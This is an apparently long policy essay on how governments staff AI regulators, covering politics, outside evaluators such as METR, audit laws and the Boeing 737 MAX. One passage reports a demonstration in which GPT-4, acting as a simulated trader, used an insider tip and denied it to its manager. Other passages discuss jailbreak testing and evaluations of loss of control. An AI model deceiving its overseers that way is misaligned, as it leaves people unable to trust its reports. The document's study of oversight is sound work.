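Suppose ten countries set up AI regulators. Five have just had a serious accident, and their governments pay for large testing teams and pass laws that require tests. In the other five, nobody is very worried, so governments hire a few lawyers and ask developers for a yearly form. Thirty years later, all ten regulators still work as they did at the start. A researcher comparing them would find a perfect correlation between early technical staff and lasting test-based rules, even if the staff had no influence on the rules.

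Some evidence suggests that politics influences staffing. *From classical to progressive liberalism*, which examines the origins of American agencies, cites a study of US states that found stronger competition between parties was associated with civil service reform. Parties that expect to lose power may prefer officials whom their rivals can't easily replace.

Even if politics came first, early expertise could still matter. The political bargain might determine who is hired, and those officials might then write the rules. In that case a government that hired different people would get different rules, which is enough to make the weak claim about early expertise true. The political view is right only if the rules would have been much the same whoever the officials were.

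### Detailed statutes and discretion

How plausible this view is depends on how much the statute leaves open. According to Wikisum's *Huber and Shipan*, John Huber and Charles Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion* (2002) studied this by counting the words in US state laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, and in European labour laws. They took longer laws to leave officials less choice. This is a crude measure, since a long law can also give them wide powers.

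They expect legislators to write more detail when they disagree with the officials who will carry out the law, and when they have enough staff and time to do so. Legislators leave officials more discretion when the subject is technically complex, or when they have another way to control them. Gersen notes that US states whose legislatures could veto agency rules did write less detailed statutes.

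Kathleen Bawn described a related choice in 1995. According to Wikisum's summary, legislators trade off two kinds of uncertainty, because making an agency more predictable also makes it less likely to find the best technical answer.

AI is complex, and few legislatures can write technical detail about it, so statutes are likely to be broad and leave a lot to officials. In Huber and McCarty's model, weak agencies also get more leeway, which supports the same expectation. This is a difficulty for the political view, because if a law requires developers to reduce "serious risks" and leaves an office to decide what those are, the first people in that office have a great deal of influence. The view is more convincing for a statute that lists the products, the tests and the deadlines.

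### Politicians who choose between agencies

Politicians may also have several agencies to choose from. Foarta (2022), in *How Organizational Capacity Can Improve Electoral Accountability*, models a politician who divides a programme's budget between an independent agency with high capacity and a low-capacity agency whose spending he can steer towards causes or firms he favours. The low-capacity agency is cheaper for small programmes, but its costs rise faster as the programme grows.

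Some made-up numbers illustrate the conflict. An independent regulator can inspect AI developers for £45,000 each. A small unit in a ministry can do its first inspection for £10,000, and each further one costs £10,000 more than the last. The cheapest plan gives the unit four inspections and the regulator the rest. But if the minister values control over each inspection at £20,000, he will give the unit six, because he treats even the sixth, which costs £60,000, as if it cost £40,000, less than the regulator's £45,000. The two additional inspections cost the public £20,000 more than if the regulator had done them.

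Voters in the model can't see how much the programme is needed, but they can see which agency gets the money. They do best by re-electing a politician only if he gives the capable agency more than he would like, and they expect this to continue in later years. As a result, the capable agency keeps its role for a long time, but programmes are somewhat bloated.

Foarta's real-world example is the 2008 financial crisis. The rescue began with a programme run by the US Treasury, under the president's control. As it became unpopular, more of the work moved to the independent Federal Reserve, which knew financial markets well.

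If politicians can move work like this, the founding staff of any one AI office matter less, because a government that is unhappy with the office can give the work to another. But the model takes each agency's capacity as given and mostly leaves out expertise. The Federal Reserve was available in 2008 because earlier governments had spent decades building it, and a government that wants to move AI testing to a more capable body likewise needs one to exist already.

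### The case for legislating before hiring

On the political view, a government should pass a law first and hire experts afterwards. A legal duty with a deadline gives a finance ministry a reason to release money and the head of a new agency an argument for higher pay, whereas an advisory unit has to justify its funding again at every budget. Companies can also ignore experts who have no powers, as they can ignore the British institute's assessments today.

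Gersen gives a theoretical reason why expertise might follow power. In a model by the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, officials are most willing to gather new information when it could change a decision, so officials who can't act on a test result have less reason to run the test.

Evidence from AI regulation so far gives this view only mixed support. Britain staffed its institute well without giving it statutory powers, so a legal duty is not the only way to get specialists. The EU's AI Office got its powers while its safety unit was still small, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee specialists, at least not quickly.

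Deadlines have similar limits. Gersen notes that they can make reluctant officials act, but that unreasonable deadlines can lead to bad decisions that courts then overturn. The EPA began under similar pressure. President Nixon assembled it in 1970 from the staff of several existing programmes while Congress was passing environmental laws "at breakneck speed", as the legal scholar McGarity recalls. Legislating quickly produced an agency, but its first leaders had little time to work out how its different specialists should make decisions together.

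A law might also reduce the number of experts a government needs. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, models a company that does research to get a product approved. Research is expensive, so the company does just enough to convince whoever decides. If politicians are keen to approve new drugs, the company can bring them thin evidence. A more sceptical agency gets better evidence out of the same company, even if its officials understand the data no better than the politicians do. But the company will give up on research if meeting the agency's standard costs more than approval is worth.

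On this view, a strict legal standard for AI could make developers run tests that the state can't. But Tai assumes that the agency understands the evidence and that the company can withhold its results but not fake them. The agency might therefore need fewer staff to run experiments, but it would still need some who know how.

### Correcting a law written without experts

The main objection to legislating first is that people who don't understand a technology may regulate the wrong thing. For instance, they might tie every duty to a measure that stops reflecting how dangerous a system is. The mistake gets harder to undo once companies have paid to comply.

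People who would legislate first answer this by proposing laws that others can correct. The simplest way is through delegated rules, where the statute states the aim and officials fill in the details, which they can later change without a new act. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the Commission amend its compute thresholds. McNollgast gives the same reason for delegation in general, that it allows policy to adjust as knowledge and circumstances change. Delegation works less well if the statute itself rests on the wrong idea, because officials who can change a threshold may not be allowed to replace the measure it applies to.

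A review clause requires someone to examine the law and report on it by a certain date. This usefully puts the subject back on the agenda, but the legislature still has to agree on a change. In the testing example, a report showing that 5 weeks is too short would not stop the president from vetoing an increase to 6.

A sunset clause is stronger, because the law or the agency's authority expires unless the legislature renews it. If politicians disagree and the rule lapses, the required testing time goes back to zero. The president would then again accept anything below 8 weeks, so the original bargain of 6 weeks becomes possible. The danger is that a president who has come to prefer no rule at all can get that outcome by doing nothing.

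American environmental law suggests that legislatures do reopen statutes, though not always to fix technical mistakes. Congress revised its major environmental laws repeatedly between 1977 and 1990, each time reducing the EPA's discretion and adding deadlines. It seems to have been acting on distrust of the agency at least as much as correcting errors in the rules.

All of these clauses need expertise by the time someone uses them. If a law requires a review after three years and the office still has no one who can test a model, the reviewers will have to ask the companies whether the law is working. So under the political view, expertise can come second, but probably not much later than the first review.

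### Where the two views predict different things

Both views can explain why an agency has kept its approach for thirty years, so its persistence doesn't help to choose between them. Evidence that new staff carried on with old rules doesn't help much either, because the staff may have inherited the founders' habits, or the old coalition may still be protecting the rules. Other observations would separate the two views more clearly.

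| Observation | If early expertise decides | If politics decides |
|---|---|---|
| A new majority takes power and the agency's staff stay | The approach changes little | The approach changes, perhaps without a new law |
| Two agencies have similar laws and political support but different founding staff | Their rules differ and stay different | Their rules become similar |
| A well-supported agency starts with too few specialists and hires many later | It keeps the methods it started with | It moves to new methods once it has the people |
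| Someone proposes to replace an old measure | Officials resist because their tools and training depend on it | The groups that the original law favoured resist |

The Federal Trade Commission enforces American competition and consumer law. Research by Weingast and Mark Moran, which McCubbins cites, found that the commission changed its mix of cases after the membership of the relevant Senate committee changed. That supports the political view, although Gersen notes that other scholars have challenged the finding. An agency can also drop one kind of case more easily than it can learn a new way of measuring something. Politics might decide which companies an AI regulator pursues, while the regulator's early expertise still limits how it can test their models.

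Britain could provide a test of this view if it passes an AI statute while its institute still has a large technical staff. If early expertise matters, the statute should rely heavily on evaluations the institute already knows how to run. If ministers instead choose a simple reporting duty because that is what their supporters will accept, the view that politics decides would look stronger.

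## The view that governments can buy expertise from outside evaluators

The first two views assume that a government needs its own AI specialists at some point, but disagree about how much it matters to have them early. A third view is that a government can mostly do without them by hiring outside evaluators. These evaluators already employ people who know how to test models, so a new regulator could pay for tests, much as a city pays an engineering firm to inspect a bridge.

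If governments can buy expertise from outside evaluators, the founding staff of an AI regulator matter much less, because an agency that buys its tests can change suppliers when the technology changes and has no testing department of its own to defend the old method.

### What evaluators can offer

The best argument for buying expertise is speed, since some civil service hiring rounds take about six months. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute, started work in the summer of 2023. By September it had signed up ARC Evals, the group that became METR, and in October it added Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. At the AI Safety Summit that November, Apollo, then about six months old, showed GPT-4 acting as a stock trader in a simulation. The model used an insider tip and then denied it to its manager.

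Evaluators can also get money and people that agencies struggle to get. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its August 2026 funding update. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026), which is not bound by a government pay scale, described hiring researchers out of top PhD programmes and moving some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs.

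A small team can carry out an outside evaluation. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

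That is 27.5 person-weeks for one question at one company. Asking five questions of that size at six companies every year would take 825 person-weeks, or about 18 full-time people. A large government can afford that many people, but they would equal close to half of the AI Office's safety unit, so it is easy to see why an agency would want to buy the work.

Several governments could also share the cost, since a good test is expensive to write but cheap to run again. METR released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale, and at least one government unit uses it. A small country that can't staff a testing team might still read the same evaluator's report as other governments. But if the evaluator misses something, every government that relies on it will miss it too.

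### Three ways to use an evaluator

Governments can use evaluators in three main ways, and the important difference is who the evaluator has to please.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contract | The agency | Taxpayers | The agency can't tell good work from bad |
| Developer-paid audit | The developer, within rules set by law | The developer | The auditor wants to be hired again |
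| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from a list the state approves | The developer | Verifiers compete by being lenient |

In the third and least familiar arrangement, the government authorises private bodies to certify developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary version, in which certified developers get some protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. The government then supervises a few private bodies instead of every model, but it still has to notice when one of them starts selling certificates that are too easy to get.

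METR's work at Anthropic fits none of the three, because METR relies on donations and neither the state nor Anthropic pays it for the work.

### Contracts so far

The EU's AI Office is probably the clearest example of a regulator buying outside expertise. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf, and in 2025 the Office announced a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance. Five of its six lots each covered one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and broader social harms. Contractors would run workshops on how each harm could come about, build evaluation tools, write a standard procedure for assessing the risk, and monitor for changes. The sixth lot was for software to test AI agents.

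Split evenly, the money comes to about €1.5 million per lot, which would pay for a decent small team but is modest for an entire field such as cyber offence. The tender asked contractors to design the reference procedure for assessing a risk as well as to carry out tests, so the Office was in effect buying part of its first framing from outside.

Britain, by contrast, used its 2023 partnerships to supplement a technical team that the taskforce was building at the same time. Much of the institute's spending on outsiders now goes to research grants. Its Alignment Project, launched in 2025, offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Grants are good for developing new methods but less suitable for checking a particular company by a particular date, because the researchers largely choose the question and the method.

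### How a purchase can go wrong

Suppose an AI office has lawyers and procurement officers but no one who has tested a model, and it wants to know whether a new chatbot would give a user instructions for a biological weapon.

A government that hires an outside evaluator first has to write a specification. Suppose its lawyers ask for "a robust test of the model's safeguards", and a contractor offers to try ten different attacks. If each attack independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The model will therefore probably pass, although an attacker with a few hundred tries would almost certainly succeed. The contractor would need about 60 tries to bring the chance of a false pass below 5%. An official who had run such tests would have written that number into the contract, along with the attackers' hours and required skill.

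One firm bids €80,000 to put 500 automated questions to the model. Another bids €900,000 to have novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the chatbot's help. The second test is much closer to what the office wants to know, but the first looks like better value when the office scores bids on price and number of questions.

The office then checks bidders for conflicts of interest. It can ask whether a bidder owns shares in the developer or earns fees from it, but it may not think to ask who recently worked there or whether the bidder hopes for access to the developer's next model. If the office excludes everyone with any connection to the developer, it may have no bidders left, because the field is small.

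The contractor that wins the bid needs access to the model, and the developer offers the ordinary commercial version with a limit on the number of queries. A specialist would ask for more, such as a version without the safeguards, which would show what a user could get from the model if the safeguards failed. Only the government office has the legal power to demand that version, but it doesn't know that such a version exists, so the contractor tests only the commercial one.

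After some months the contractor sends a draft report, and the developer gets a chance to correct errors. The developer says the testers misused the model and that its own tests found no problem. The contractor disagrees, and the office has to decide which of them is right. It might hire a second contractor to judge the first, but that would cost more and the office would still have to decide whom to believe.

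Finally, the office accepts the contractor's report and pays for it. If the office uses the findings to fine the developer, its officials have to defend a method they didn't choose and can't explain. The contractor could appear as a witness, but the office would still be responsible for deciding to rely on the evidence.

These problems can arise even with an honest contractor, because most of the damage happens in the specification and the request for access, before the evaluator starts testing.

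### The intelligent customer

Nuclear regulators have long dealt with this problem, because reactor safety involves more specialities than most agencies can employ. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards allow a regulator to get outside technical advice, but the regulator remains responsible for its decisions. It must have enough core competence to make informed decisions, and the means to assess both the advice it buys and the information operators submit.

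Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation makes a similar demand of companies that run nuclear sites, and the term "intelligent customer" is best known from this use. A company may use contractors for safety work, but it needs staff who understand why the work is necessary and can specify it, supervise it and review the result. It can't answer an inspector's question by saying the contractor dealt with it.

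An AI office probably needs to employ people who have personally designed and run evaluations, at least one for each kind of test it buys. They can leave most of the testing to outside teams, but they need to stay good at it, which is hard if they spend all their time managing contracts. It may therefore be worth keeping some tests in-house even when an outside team would be cheaper.

This requirement makes the third view much less appealing. A government that buys expertise needs fewer specialists of its own, but those few must be unusually good and must be in place before it signs the first contract.

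### Illinois and the White House accord

American policy has recently moved towards audits that developers pay for. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require them. Large frontier developers must hire an independent third party to audit them every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as such, whichever is later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI without this requirement.

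Illinois's AI safety law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also screens auditors for conflicts of interest. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of material it has published, according to another firm, Wilson Sonsini.

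DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as a check of compliance with the part of the law on developers' safety frameworks. The auditor reports whether the developer complied and makes recommendations. Skadden reads the audit requirement more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. On either reading, an auditor could find full compliance with a framework that commits the developer to little.

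The federal arrangement is voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord set no dates, but in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

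By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

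A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It would also have to hire the auditor a month before the standards are due, which is a little odd. Hiring early could be useful if the auditor helps improve the standards, but the auditor would then be partly checking its own work.

### Who judges the auditors

Both arrangements need someone to decide whether an auditor is any good. In financial auditing, American accountants mostly policed themselves until Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The board can do this because accountants largely agree on what correct accounts look like.

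Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, thinks the science is not yet developed enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An auditor's conclusion therefore rests largely on judgment. She proposes publishing the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

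If Cotra is right, the meaning of "generally accepted auditing standards" will be uncertain in Illinois in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company held the meetings and ran the tests that its framework describes, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether those tests were good enough. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the delay until 2028 as about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

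The state's attorney general is responsible for enforcement. So a prosecutor's office would have to notice that an auditor had missed something, and it is unclear who there could do that. The state may need its own specialists to supervise the auditors even though the developers pay for the audits.

### Income and access

Money can compromise an evaluator's independence, but in AI the need for access may be the bigger problem. A developer that dislikes a report can deny the same evaluators access next time.

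Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this. It announces "employee-like access" for a METR team and says evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, which has a business partnership with Anthropic and helps its own clients adopt Claude. Accenture is too big to depend on that income, but a similar arrangement would raise questions about a financial auditor's independence.

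METR has less of a conflict of interest, although it accepted free tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic for the 2026 study and used them mostly to analyse data.

Critics think this is far from enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI developers. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

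The objection about authority seems right. The one about independence is harder to settle, because METR has published unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). It also criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR more access between the two reviews.

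Still, published reviews are a biased sample if a developer can stop publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose in their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers cannot tell how many reviews developers have vetoed.

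An evaluator that needs a developer's goodwill may also soften its own report, and outsiders can't easily tell. METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, apart from cases it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That assurance doesn't cover what an evaluator might itself choose to leave out. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to hold back.

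Developers also have a fair reason to be careful about access. Attackers stole a key to public AI models from METR in March 2026, and in May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information but calls both incidents near misses. Every outside group with deep access is another place secrets can leak from, and a regulator that wants such access for its contractors will also have to pay for their security.

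### The evidence Anthropic redacted

These limits came up in the British Parliament on November 30, 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was telling senior MPs about new principles for AI, including independent verification. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence, and asked whether the companies would really follow such principles. Burnham said he had spoken to the companies directly, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry wanted intervention. He did not address the redactions in his answer. Byrne (2026) published the transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

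The document behind Byrne's question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Byrne instead described the evidence as being about how Anthropic uses AI "to keep AI safe". METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

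The terms gave METR more freedom than it would have had if Anthropic could veto its report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR used that right, reporting that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

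Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR, too, lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Byrne had already asked Anthropic for the full report, in a letter of November 27. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote that the information was commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He conceded that there was a case against publishing the material, but said this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11.

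The outside experts reached a conclusion and were open about what they had left out, but the legislature still can't check it. A government that buys its own evaluation can require the full report in the contract, provided it also has a legal right to the developer's information. It then needs staff who can interpret the report. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which suggests that a committee of MPs might struggle to assess even the complete text without help.

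### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Civil aviation has tested delegation on a much larger scale. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. In 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of it in-house.

For each new aircraft, the manufacturer writes plans for showing that every part of the design meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to examine itself. For the rest, authorised employees of the manufacturer examine the evidence and decide on the FAA's behalf whether the design complies. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its specialists. In 2009 Boeing moved to a newer system in which the company chose them and managed them as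 a unit. The unit eventually had about 1,500 Boeing employees, overseen by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people.

The 737 MAX was an update of an old design, and its larger engines changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS began as a limited function for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but during development Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail much further and made it depend on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

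During the project, the FAA increased the share of certification plans it delegated from about a third to almost nine in ten by late 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019. It did not consider the amount of delegation unsafe in itself, but it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks of it were adequate. Information about the software had reached different groups in fragments, and Boeing had not updated key documents when the design changed. The panel recommended reviewing whether the oversight office had enough experienced specialists.

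This is close to the failure in the hypothetical purchase, because the FAA decided what to delegate based on an outdated idea of what it was delegating. The agency had been technically strong for decades, so the problem was too little specialist attention at the time, which is hard to blame on weak founding staff.

A lack of expertise is only part of the explanation. The House Transportation Committee's final report, in September 2020, described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over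 the life of the fleet. The agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and more engineers would not necessarily have changed that decision.

Although others blamed delegation, a committee of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and needed improvement more than replacement, citing the very low accident rate of American airlines. That record is a serious argument for the third view. But delegation worked for a long time in an industry with experienced inspectors, mature standards and a legal right to see the design, which AI evaluation mostly lacks. However, METR and Apollo are more independent of AI developers than Boeing's employees were of Boeing.

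In a law passed in December 2020, Congress continued to let manufacturers' employees check aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but strengthened the agency's ability to oversee them. The FAA has to approve each person a large manufacturer puts forward for this work, and it assigns its own safety advisers to them. Before it lets the company check a critical new feature, it has to review the assumptions behind that feature, including how pilots will react. Supervisors who put pressure on these employees face penalties. The law also authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists such as software engineers and human factors experts.

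The FAA also took work back from Boeing. From 2019 its own inspectors issued the final airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue the certificates again in alternate weeks. The FAA could take over the work and hand it back because it still employed people who knew how to do it.

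## What older regulators show about early staffing

Some regulators are old enough for anyone to see whether their first approach lasted. It is harder to tell why it lasted.

### What proof would need

A convincing test would compare pairs of agencies with similar laws, political support and industries, where one agency had many specialists when it wrote its first rules and the other had few. Researchers would have to measure staffing before the rules existed, because an agency that chooses a rule based on laboratory tests will then hire people to run the laboratory. They would also have to follow both agencies for about thirty years and record how each sets requirements and checks compliance.

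Different first rules within each pair of agencies would support the weak claim. The strong claim also requires the difference to last after the poorly staffed agency has caught up. If that agency hires forty engineers in its tenth year and has moved from paperwork to testing by its fifteenth, its poor early staffing did harm but didn't permanently set its approach.

The test wouldn't need a large sample. If early expertise made no difference, the better-staffed agency would end up with the more test-based rules in about half of the pairs. The chance of it doing so in all five of five pairs would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. If one pair went the other way, a researcher would need about eight pairs in all for similar confidence. But even one good pair is hard to find. A country rarely has two drug regulators, and two countries with similar ones may have copied each other.

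Agencies under the same politicians can differ a lot in expertise. American Affairs describes how an expert named Uhler came to run the US Steamboat Inspection Service at the height of the patronage era, without any politician's involvement, while the same politicians were filling the Post Office with thousands of loyalists. But inspecting boilers and delivering letters are such different jobs that comparing the two agencies' later histories can't show much about staffing.

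Measuring expertise is also difficult. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched US agencies for cases that might hold lessons for AI, and measured expertise by the share of employees with doctorates. The EPA ranked at the 96th percentile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at the 88th and the Securities and Exchange Commission at the 73rd. These figures describe recent staff, so they can't show how much expertise an agency had when it began. A doctorate is also a rough guide to whether someone can test a product.

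### The period in which an agency began

The statistical work closest to the question is a study of personnel rules, *The process of bureaucratization* (Meyer and Brown, 1977). Meyer and Brown used surveys from 1966 and 1972 to study more than 200 finance departments of American cities, counties and states. They asked whether the period when a department began was related to how formal its hiring and promotion procedures were decades later.

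Departments founded before civil service reform spread tended to have less formal procedures than newer ones, even though all of them now worked in the same country at the same time. Departments with more formal procedures also tended to have more layers of management, and those with more layers left more personnel decisions to lower levels. An early difference could therefore affect parts of an organisation that its founders had never thought about.

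This is evidence that founding conditions can last. But a founding date is a proxy for everything that was common at the time, including laws, political habits and management fashions, and Meyer and Brown had no measure of what the first staff knew. They also found that current outside pressure affected how formal a department was, so the departments had not simply kept their original form. Accounting is also fairly routine work, and a finance department with an old promotion rule faces much less pressure to change than a regulator whose industry has just replaced its main technology.

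### How often governments end agencies

An agency's approach can hardly last for decades unless the agency does. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) traced 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them still existed in 1973, so only about 15% had gone.

Kaufman's sample made agencies look more durable than they were. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, points out that the sample missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. It also covered only the executive departments, where agencies may be safer than independent commissions. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that many of Kaufman's organisations performed core state functions, which governments rarely give up.

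Lewis instead studied 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997, which is 59%, although he prints 62%. He estimated that a surviving agency was about two-thirds more likely to end in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action.

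One of his examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had angered some members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices and Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi. When the Eisenhower administration took office, the new agriculture secretary closed the bureau and divided its functions between two other services. The bureau's technical expertise did not protect it from the opposition its analysis had created.

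Boin and colleagues came closer to holding politics constant. They studied 63 organisations from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, all founded during the same economic crisis and under a Democratic president and Congress. By 2007 only 16 still existed. Those created by law had lasted about 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the others, and the eight that began with an executive or departmental order had lasted less than nine. This is a good way to test the effect of an agency's legal design, but nobody has done the same for the expertise of its first staff.

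The New Deal organisations also complicate Lewis's explanation. Democrats created them, and a Democratic president and Congress ended 83% of those that didn't survive.

van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, followed 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011, of which 68 were still in existence at the end. They wanted to know whether agencies compete for money and political attention much as restaurants in one neighbourhood compete for customers. Once there were more than 66 agencies, each additional one made it more likely that others would end. Crowding at the time of founding had a lasting effect as well. By their estimate, an agency that began when there were ten more agencies than usual ran roughly a 20% higher risk of ending in every later year.

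That resembles imprinting, but it might also mean that governments create less important agencies when they already have many. The number of other agencies doesn't show whether the new one employed engineers.

In the same data, agencies that changed their stated mission in the two years before a relevant change in the law were about four times as likely to end as otherwise expected. Those that changed it in the two years afterwards were much safer. This might explain why some agencies keep an old approach, since a cautious agency head could conclude that it is better to wait for Congress. But such changes were rare, and the result seems fragile. *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, an earlier draft by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues on the same 142 agencies, found that changing the mission made no significant difference.

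### The survival of an approach

These studies count agencies, but the claim about early expertise concerns what agencies do. An agency can survive while replacing all its methods, or disappear while its methods continue elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, as Lewis notes, it created a new board in the Department of Transportation to do the remaining work.

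Researchers disagree about when an agency has ended. Kaufman counted an agency as gone only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared, while Lewis also counted some that had changed their name, location and functions. *Organizational Demography* treats even a new name as a possible break with the past, as when the Dutch government renamed its air traffic control service in 1998 to reflect a more European role. A stricter definition of survival leads researchers to count more deaths, which explains part of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's results.

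Kuipers and colleagues use a more helpful distinction from the political scientist Peter Hall, who separates routine adjustments to existing policy instruments, replacement of those instruments, and changes of goals. For an AI office, raising a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations would be a routine adjustment. Replacing the threshold with tests of what a model can do would be a change of instruments. Shifting the office's job from preventing misuse to limiting how fast AI improves itself would be a change of goals.

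Agencies make routine adjustments all the time, so these are weak evidence against the strong claim that founders fix an agency's approach. New instruments are much better evidence, because an agency that replaces its main way of checking an industry, with or without a new law, has departed from the approach its founders chose.

American drug regulation, American nuclear regulation and European data protection give three very different pictures of this.

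| | US drugs | US nuclear power | European data protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First staff | Chemists | Reactor physicists and engineers | Mainly lawyers and caseworkers |
| First rules | Honest labels and pure ingredients, checked after sale (1906) | A permit to build and then a licence to operate (1956) | General duties for anyone who handles personal data (2018) |
| What lasted | Review before sale, which dates from 1938 | The two-step licence and a radiation limit from 1962 | Heavy reliance on complaints and documents |
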